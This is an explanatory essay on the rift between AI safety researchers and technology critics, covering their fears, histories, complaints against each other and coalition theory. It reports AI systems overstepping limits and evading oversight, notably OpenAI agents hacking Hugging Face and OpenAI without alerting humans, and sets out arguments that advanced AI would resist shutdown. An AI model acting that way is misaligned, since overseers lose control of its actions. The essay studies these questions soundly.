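# Why AI safety researchers and critics of the technology industry rarely work together, and what joint work would need

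## The two groups and how they came to be at odds

Two groups warn the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety researchers study or campaign on the large-scale dangers of advanced systems, such as loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Technology critics are scholars, journalists and campaigners who see AI chiefly as a question of power, labour, discrimination and inequality; the academics among them call their field AI ethics. Both groups often face the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and tend to doubt that those companies take their responsibilities seriously. Yet the two groups seldom write, campaign or lobby together.

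### What each group fears

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the people responsible for them and nobody can correct or stop them. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he warns that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, "would go catastrophically wrong" if people built it with today's methods and understanding.

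The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, sympathetically sets out the reasoning behind this fear in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that people can in principle build a machine that far exceeds them in the mental abilities needed to take power, and that they may do it within years. Such a machine could have almost any goal, since intelligence does not by itself make a goal humane. Nearly every goal would also give the machine a reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown, because it would achieve less once switched off. Its builders must therefore first solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, or risk a conflict that humanity could lose. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but he thinks the case for it is good enough that ignoring it would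 be foolish.

In the stock example, as Aaronson tells it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, someone puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and asks for as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out how to convert the whole solar system into paperclips. Safety researchers call a danger on this scale an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

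They can now also point to a real incident. In the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, NPR's September 2026 guide to the factions in the dispute. The hack was far less serious than human extinction, but nobody had approved the agents' actions.

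Technology critics usually start from a product already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published "Gender Shades", an audit (a test by outsiders) of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. If a police force or an employer relies on software with errors like these, the errors harm people who had no say in its design. The NPR guide lists other worries of the AI ethics camp: exploitation of workers, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the environmental damage done by data centres. Many of these worries stem from a concern about power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few hands through control of AI.

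The two groups' fears rest on nearly opposite views of the technology. Safety researchers worry about systems that will be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Gebru, in a summary of her interview in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), describes "faulty, unreliable systems" that company heads market as superintelligent. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) warns that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care, where it isn't ready. Both views can be true, since a system can be unreliable at one task and dangerously capable at another, but they lead people to look for problems in different places.

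### Separate origins

AI safety developed largely outside universities. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson dated its early heyday to 2006 and 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and co-founder of MIRI, was writing a long series of essays on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field's argument its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Two years later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which recast the worry as faults that engineers could study in ordinary machine learning. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.

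This shift towards experiment mattered to outsiders such as Aaronson. He had known the community since about 2006 but kept his distance, because he thought it had neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory, and so no way to find out when it was wrong. He changed his mind once language models such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test, and took a year's leave to work at OpenAI.

Technology critics have different intellectual origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their science and machines. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century control theory. In their account, the two communities often had no real contact, which made them prone to talk past each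 other.

"Gender Shades" appeared at the first meeting of what is now FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which became the main venue for such audits. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical-AI team. She lost that job in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to TIME. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to Fortune (2022), studies AI from the perspective of the people most likely to suffer its harms. Many critics took the episode as proof of how a large AI company treats unwelcome research. Two years later, by contrast, Aaronson described his safety work at OpenAI as an attractive offer.

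The two groups still work at different institutions. Safety researchers tend to come from computer science, mathematics or philosophy. They work at MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or AI companies, and they publish on LessWrong and at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the means available, and to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Effective altruism's best-known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Among the critics, computer scientists such as Gebru work alongside linguists, philosophers and social scientists at universities and at organizations such as DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. DAIR began with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among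 others.

By 2022 the distance between the two groups had become a public quarrel. In a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) described one set of teams working on bias and privacy and another, present at fewer companies, working on alignment. She thought the fight was unnecessary, pointing out that researchers who study the present effects of global warming do not usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects.

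Aaronson was blunter that November, in a lecture to an effective altruism club in Austin. He said that newcomers hear "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" as near-synonyms and then learn that they are "two communities that despise each other". He likened them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. He also had the impression that AI ethics people are almost all on the political left, while alignment people are often centrists or libertarians. He gave no figures and said that he was oversimplifying radically. In 2024, Häggström called the quip overly pointed but truer than one might wish. In March 2023, an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models brought the quarrel to a much wider public.

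### Where the groups stand in late 2026

Safety researchers have received a lot of attention in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his employers, past and present, of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and other chief executives then called for a slowdown. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers to listen. But according to a press report quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, about six representatives came to a meeting Soares had planned with one, and they arrived with questions such as how much time was left.

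This dismayed critics. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists treated Coxon's claims as expert testimony because he had helped to build the technology. In it, the linguist Emily Bender says the public needs "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies. The essay also repeats the distraction argument, that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political effort away from harms happening now. Critics also gained recognition in the same season, when Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports a later CNN interview in which she objected that debate about hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry with China leaves discrimination and concentrated power in the background.

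Two other camps are distinct from both groups. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with little or no regulation. The NPR guide places the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks near the centre of this camp. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that accelerationists accuse safety campaigners of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Gebru also complains of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, but she wants courts to hold the companies liable under existing law, while accelerationists want the companies left alone.

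The populist right, whose best-known voices are Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, objects to job losses, the industry's political power, and threats to children and traditional values. Some of these objections overlap with what critics say about labour and power. But the NPR guide's account of the camp doesn't mention discrimination, and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology. According to the New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, populists on the left and right now agree on reining in AI but on little else.

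This report groups both effective altruists and the people NPR's guide calls "safetyists" with the safety researchers. The guide also separates these two, because the altruists mostly provide money while the safetyists do the research and campaigning, but it lists Yudkowsky, who researches and campaigns, as an effective altruist. This report treats chief executives such as Amodei separately, because they voice the safety researchers' fears but also run the companies that critics accuse. Much of the ill feeling between the groups comes from critics who do not distinguish these executives from the safety researchers.

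### Objections to the two-camp picture

Bender rejects the usual story of a split. In a July 2023 post, whose opening OODA Loop reproduces, she argues that the word "schism" implies a whole that broke apart, and that the two groups were never one. She is right about the history. People with different training built the two fields in different places, and they fell out only after they had met. But her objection is a stronger argument against the word than against the existence of two groups. Her own post describes two camps and favors one, contrasting people who spread "fantasies" of all-powerful AI with people who document actual harm. More recently, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has argued that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, a starting point that few safety researchers could accept.

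Bristow and his co-authors argue instead that people do not divide into the two stereotyped camps, one that cares only about extinction and thinks in technical terms, and another that cares only about social harm and dismisses every advance as hype. People disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether game theory dictates the course of technology, and whether AI companies are antidemocratic, and a person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the others. Security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries fit neither stereotype. Bristow and his co-authors also warn that the stereotypes can become accurate if people start to choose their opinions by camp.

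Part of this evidence is hard to check. The account of the stereotypes relies on press articles, blogs and social media posts, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas acknowledge in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)*, and the full paper withholds some references to protect individuals. Still, the central point needs little proof, because members of each group visibly disagree with one another. In the discussion under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a LessWrong post, one commenter welcomes a split between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people in the same community who do not.

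The labels also have faults. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and an arrest based on a faulty face match is a safety problem too. "Ethics" doesn't separate the groups either, since longtermism is itself a position in ethics. Some critics also use "existential risk" for threats to the existence of a particular community. The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are now the least accurate, because bias will not go away soon and, as Häggström points out, many experts expect the decisive advances within years.

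The two names are still usable if they refer only to what a person takes to be the main danger. Bristow and colleagues themselves find a fundamental disagreement about whether people will be able to build agents beyond anyone's control. Safety researchers generally think they eventually will, while critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues also find that the groups differ in values, with safety researchers wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and critics wanting to put the worst-off first. Häggström sees an existing division of labour between the fields, with grey areas.

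Some people fall between the two groups. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is now at the AI Now Institute. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED panel, she warns that AI in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures, but also says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. On the same panel, Yoshua Bengio, among the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction, also warns about concentrated power. Aaronson wants one field that covers every worry, from the most immediate to the most speculative. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is even harder to place. He calls fears of an AI takeover overblown and tells TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", a view that a technology critic might share. His remedy is open-weight models, whose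 trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many safety researchers consider these models dangerous because nobody can recall them after release.

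## What each side holds against the other

Safety researchers and technology critics have put most of their complaints about each other in writing. Some are about facts, such as whether talk of extinction draws money away from work on discrimination, and evidence could settle those. Others are about values, such as whether helping the worst-off matters more than helping the most people. Complaints about motives probably do the most damage, because a person accused of bad faith can't easily disprove it. Many of the published complaints mix all three kinds.

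Häggström found that calls for the other side to stop talking come overwhelmingly from the critics, though he had expected them from both sides. Safety researchers almost never tell him that they object to the critics' work, only that they object to being told to keep quiet. But Häggström is on the safety side himself, and Bristow and colleagues report that some people in the safety camp have also shown contempt, dismissing the critics' concerns as "pet issues" or mere arguments about status.

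### The distraction argument

The critics' most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this case, and so have Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the complaint into explicit steps:

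1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes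 and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. A bigger problem is that their examples don't quite address the critics' complaint. Newsom's deepfake bills show that politicians still gave some attention to present harms, but critics claim they would have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Testing that claim would require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which can't be done with a list of bills.

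Critics often object to how much money the safety field receives. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, says in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views might have had room without them. The safety field is well funded, but its funding displaced the critics' work only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that work. A donor who fears extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead. Displacement is more plausible with the fellowships, since a congressional office can listen to only so many advisers.

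Häggström describes the two possibilities with a simple model in which AI safety and AI ethics both belong to a larger field, the study of AI's effects on society as a whole. If that field has a fixed pool of attention and money, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But if worry about AI safety convinces people that the larger field matters, the pool grows, and ethics may end up with more than it had. He calls this an empirical question, and says the first studies suggest that the pool grows but don't settle the question.

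The distraction argument also has the unstated premise that existential risk from AI deserves less attention than the problems it draws attention away from. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic, has called that risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Häggström agrees that money should move elsewhere if she is right. The argument therefore depends on the older disagreement about whether AI could escape human control, and on a value judgement about how to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against certain harm to fewer people.

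According to Data & Society's annotated reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Khlaaf objects to people who say that future AI is dangerous enough to need regulation but that existing harms need none. She argues that a society unable to prevent algorithmic discrimination today is poorly prepared for anything worse. A safety researcher who wants both kinds of harm regulated could agree with both points.

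### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Critics also argue that AI companies profit from warnings about their own products. Bristow and colleagues list ways this could work. Talk of extinction suggests that the technology is powerful, which helps with publicity, hiring and investment. It also makes executives look like the only people who understand the danger, so politicians turn to them for advice. The companies can then ask for rules so costly that smaller rivals cannot comply, or for rules that cover only hypothetical future systems and ignore today's problems with copyright, privacy and pay. If this is right, academics and campaigners may help the companies without intending to.

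Some critics go further and say that people raise the alarm on purpose, to divert attention. Häggström calls these claims conspiracy theories. Swoboda and colleagues add that the strategy would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop its staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If OpenAI wanted to alarm the public, it had little reason to silence people who could help do so. This reply is partly convincing, though a company might welcome vague alarm about future models and still want to hide specific faults in its own.

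The claims about regulation are easier to test because they lead to opposite predictions. Large companies should support strict bills if they want heavy rules to keep out rivals, but oppose any bill that binds them now if they want rules that never affect them. Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because it could burden California's AI companies, which fits badly with the idea that laws on catastrophic risk are a favour to the industry. But this was only one bill, and a company can support a law in public while working to weaken it in private.

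The executives' own behaviour feeds the suspicion. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, says that newcomers hear chief executives warn that their technology might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown doesn't remove the suspicion, because a slower pace could protect a leading company's position even though it would cost Anthropic revenue.

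A warning can be true no matter who gains from it, and some critics accept this. Bristow and colleagues report that these critics would like safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could do so without giving up any of their own claims.

### The field's part in building the companies

The most solid of the critics' complaints is that people from the safety movement helped to found and staff the companies they now warn about. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, made the case to Hendrix. Torres said that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in these circles before they co-founded DeepMind, and that they founded it because they believed superintelligence would be the most important event in human history. OpenAI and Anthropic,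 in Torres's account, grew out of the same ideas. Torres thinks that profit explains only half of what these companies do, or less, and that without the ideas "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do.)

AI safety research still has close ties to AI companies. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the safety community. She found that much of the community's research comes from staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or from nonprofits funded by effective altruists.

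Häggström concedes that the heads of all three companies at least say they care about safety but race ahead anyway, and that until about 2022 safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI down as more or less taboo. He once found it absurd to group safety researchers with accelerationists, but he understood the idea better after reading Torres.

Häggström and Torres disagree about what follows from this history, which is largely a matter of fact, because the two sides judge it by different values. Torres predicts that safety researchers who now want a slowdown will rejoin the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström objects to lumping everyone together, but many safety researchers could accept the prediction and see nothing wrong with rejoining. Häggström himself writes that getting safety right would bring enormous benefits. Torres regards superintelligence as a Western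 and colonial project that cannot bring anything good, even if it works as intended.

Torres's claim that nobody would be talking about AGI without this movement is much harder to support. By Torres's own account, Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions because they expected a profit, and they might have come to pursue AGI later without it.

Some critics also have personal reasons for this complaint. Bristow and colleagues note that some critics suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithms, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety, or at least claim to. Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known case of a critic losing her position at such a company. A well-paid safety job at an AI company can look to critics with this history like a reward for asking more convenient questions.

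### The TESCREAL critique

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres trace this history further back. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four favour enhancing human beings, settling space, creating new kinds of mind and building superhuman intelligence. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning. On its page presenting the paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became a dominant goal of the field.

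The paper makes two arguments that deserve separate answers, one of which is about the origins of AGI as an idea. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, the thinking behind AGI has its roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, such as racism and ableism, remain. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should distrust the goal of AGI, and with it the project of making AGI safe.

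The other argument is that engineers can't properly test whether AGI is safe, because unlike a system built for a specific purpose, it has no such purpose to be tested against. On this view, researchers should ask whether to build AGI at all before they try to build a safe version. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told Hendrix she would prefer tools for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling them.

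This second argument does not depend on eugenics, and parts of the safety field would accept its conclusion. MIRI, for example, also opposes building superintelligence with today's methods. Safety researchers at the companies could answer that general-purpose systems are already on sale and that somebody has to test them, however imperfectly.

The argument from ancestry has drawn much more criticism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label captures something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet they share assumptions that outsiders often miss, namely that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, although an effective altruist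 can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point with a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. People can share a general concept, such as AI safety, and hold very different conceptions of it, so a fault in one conception does not discredit the rest. They add that even the critics of TESCREAL admit they are unsure how many AI researchers endorse it.

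Torres's deeper worry is that longtermism might seem to justify almost any sacrifice of people alive now if trillions of future lives are at stake. Brennan replies that large funders spread their money across present and future causes, and that the real disagreement is about facts. In Brennan's view, people who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and those who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan understates the role of philosophy, because longtermism affects how much weight a small probability of extinction deserves. But the case for AI safety no longer depends on longtermism. Häggström, who used to appeal to future generations, now prefers to argue that everyone alive could die within years.

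Häggström also complains that the paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, unfairly. Gebru and Torres quote him as saying that machines replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, they cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". In the full sentence, Hinton ranks the two problems but asks for work on both.

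### Who decides what counts as safety

In the title of a 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, asked on whose terms AI safety should proceed. According to Data & Society's summary, they argue that a mainly technical agenda cannot answer questions about holding AI companies accountable or governing the technology. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which draws on a wider range of people and studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

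Their complaint rests on a factual claim, that technical work alone misses important causes of harm, and a claim about legitimacy, that people who will live with a technology should have a say in what counts as safe. Ahmed's research supports the view that AI safety researchers are a small group. She describes a community that sustains itself through online forums, forecasting, its own research and prize competitions. One of its main outlets, the Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators judge to be experts.

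More recent work focuses on the factual premise. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of past disasters in complex systems, argues that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organizations and incentives, and that better models and benchmarks cannot supply it. It recommends senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", employees who criticize everything. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, comes from a laboratory in Delft that draws on system safety and control theory. Bristow and colleagues trace the alignment camp to control theory too, so the two sides share more of their intellectual origins than their dispute suggests.

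Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a critics' argument that could in principle make research on AI takeover unnecessary. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if there are human failings, such as recklessness or poor regulation. Since people have good reason to correct those failings anyway, there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. They answer that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios.

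The most unusual support for the complaint about narrowness comes from a safety researcher, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, he presented an argument he had developed with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world but can measure only some of them, and asks a machine to maximize those. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually produce a state that is arbitrarily bad for that person, because it sacrifices the unmeasured features to increase the measured ones. Safety researchers use results like this to explain why a slightly wrong goal is dangerous.

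Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the mathematics, letting each feature stand for something that matters to a different person. If the designers leave one person's concern out of the goal, that person ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. So the same reasoning that supports the fear of misaligned AI also supports including more people in its design. Some participants pointed out that the conclusion may not hold when the features are linked, as they often are in practice. The result also provides no way to choose between people whose concerns conflict.

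Some companies have tried to include more people. Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two models performed equally well, and the public's version was slightly less biased. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women and with members of several ethnic minorities to draw up rules for its models. But when DeepMind's researchers presented that study, audience members asked whether it could confer democratic legitimacy when a leading developer ran it and researchers still wrote the rules. These projects address the complaint that companies never consult the public, but they leave the companies in control.

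Other people object to broadening the meaning of safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, says preventing human extinction is obviously different from making an image generator show more diverse people. He speaks for neither group, but a safety researcher might share the worry that using one word for both makes it hard to see how much work is being done on each. Some critics dislike the word for the opposite reason. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) notes that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety broadly enough to include harm to individuals and communities, but still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI" in her speech.

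Within the safety field, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes up many of the critics' arguments and proposes studying AI systems as parts of larger social systems. Such studies could settle some of the factual disagreement, but they would not by themselves give anyone outside the field more power over decisions about AI.

### Judging arguments by who makes them

Safety researchers, for their part, object first to how critics argue. They say critics spend much of their effort on the speakers' wealth, race, employers and philosophy, none of which determines whether a claim about AI is true. Bristow and colleagues cite critics who have called the fear of extinction a fetish, a fixation or a pseudo-religion, or who have suggested that elites worry about it because nothing smaller is likely to hurt them. Häggström adds that critics rarely explain why the arguments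 for existential risk are wrong, and that the explanations they do offer tend to fail under scrutiny.

The critics reasonably answer that most people cannot check a forecast about superintelligence themselves and have to decide whom to trust. A speaker's interests and record matter to that decision, and people with similar backgrounds may well miss the same things. This justifies caution about what safety researchers say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

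Safety researchers sometimes do the same thing. After complaining that critics don't engage with the arguments, Häggström offers psychological explanations for their disbelief. He suggests that they have joked about science fiction so often that they have come to believe the jokes, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups have trouble with the idea of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. Critics will probably find these explanations unfair, just as safety researchers find the TESCREAL label unfair.

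The hostility has also become personal. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot for the technology industry. Brennan reports that Torres has received death threats, and condemns the threats despite thinking Torres is wrong about nearly everything.

### Proposals too vague to enforce

Brennan also accuses Torres of proposing policies without saying how they would work. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but has criticized Yudkowsky for favouring a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it. Brennan cannot see how Torres's moratorium would hold without some threat of force. Torres has also called for societies to slow down or end technological innovation, and to rely more on deliberative democracy and Indigenous wisdom. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines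 to stay alive.

The complaint fits these proposals, but not critics in general. Gebru wants courts to apply existing liability law, and an audit like "Gender Shades" gives a regulator a number to check. Some of the recommendations in *Unsafe at any AUC*, such as traceable processes, are specific enough to write into a contract, though a law could hardly require a company's culture to tolerate curmudgeons. Burrell's preference for narrow tools is also incomplete, because companies already sell general-purpose models. Her approach would need either a ban, which would be as hard to enforce as the one Yudkowsky wants, or a reason for companies to stop.

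Safety researchers have no grounds to feel superior about this, because both groups have proposals that couldn't work in practice. Häggström says that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for alignment, and Ahmed found that researchers in the field don't agree on how to measure its progress.

### Capabilities, and what recent events have changed

One complaint is that critics deny what AI can do, and events have affected it more than the others. Transformer makes this complaint about the intellectual left in general, which is a larger group than the technology critics but gets many of its ideas from them. Left-wing magazines keep repeating that language models only predict the next word, and the writer Cory Doctorow has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Many of their readers conclude from this that the technology can't do anything important. Transformer objects that people can't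 judge what a system can achieve just from a description of how it works. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to warm the planet until one learns how it absorbs heat.

Some sceptics made predictions that have failed. In the autumn of 2025 the magazine *N+1* wrote that AI progress was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, as Transformer points out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released markedly better models. In May 2026 an OpenAI model made progress on the unit distance problem in geometry, where nobody had improved on Paul Erdős's work since 1946. The newsletter writer feifan, in *The case for AI safety*, quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Anyone who took "autocomplete" to mean that a model could only rearrange what people had already written would not have expected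 this.

But these results do not refute every version of the sceptics' view. Bender argues that training a system only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", and Transformer notes that no improvement in performance could count against such a claim. A proof is correct if its steps follow, whether or not the system that wrote it understands them. We can also infer little from her position about how dangerous a system might be, because a program that understands nothing can still break into a computer.

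Leading critics differ on what AI can do. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con and say it will make jobs worse without replacing them. In 2026 Bender still disputes that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to anything coherent, and Gebru still calls the systems unreliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, probably the most careful sceptical text, expects AI to become far more advanced. It rejects only drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, because these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

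The complaint also doesn't fit some people on the left at all. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the cover story of *Jacobin*'s special issue on AI, says in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that the technology could do serious harm and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Transformer concedes that sceptics have reasons for doubt. The technology industry spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which turned out to be of little practical use.

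The incidents of 2026 bear on a different factual dispute, about whether people would keep control of a capable system. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a common argument that they would, because a dangerous AI would have to pass several points at which humans could stop it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did not alert any human, so Schmidt's confidence was misplaced for at least one system that people had built and were supposed to be watching. The hack doesn't show that humanity would lose a larger contest, because people did find out afterwards.

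Critics can use the same incident. A researcher who follows *Unsafe at any AUC* would ask who gave the agents their access, who should have monitored them and what pressure the staff were under. A safety researcher would ask why the agents attempted the hack. Both sets of questions seem necessary, and neither group has to abandon its theory to pursue them.

The mathematics and the hack don't show whether safety research takes money from work on discrimination, or who should have a say in what counts as safe. Torres would oppose superintelligence even if it worked, so they can't change Torres's mind about it either. Someone who puts the worst-off first might now take loss of control more seriously and still object that the people in charge of preventing it work for the companies that caused the problem.

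## Why groups with overlapping aims fail to join forces

Sociologists use the word coalition for separate organisations that pool resources to pursue a shared goal. Some coalitions last for a single march, while others have a name and an office and last for years. In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) review the research and list five conditions that help coalitions form: personal ties between the groups, suitable organisational structures, compatible ideas and identities, a political setting that offers opportunities or threats, and enough resources. Facing the same companies is therefore not enough by itself to bring groups together. The research covers peace, labour, women's and other movements, so applying it to AI safety researchers and technology critics is an argument by analogy.

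### Competition for money and attention

Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, compare organisations that have similar goals with firms that sell similar products. These organisations compete for the same sympathisers' money, time and loyalty, even though their shared goals might lead them to cooperate. Zald and McCarthy expect them to fight more as money gets scarcer. Their example is the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and its Legal Defense Fund, which became a separate body in 1957 for tax reasons. Donors kept confusing the two for 22 years and often sent money to the wrong one. Their quarrel turned bitter when civil rights groups were losing income. In the early 1970s, by contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union moved into anti-war and women's rights work, where other groups were already raising funds, but there was little open conflict because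 donations were growing.

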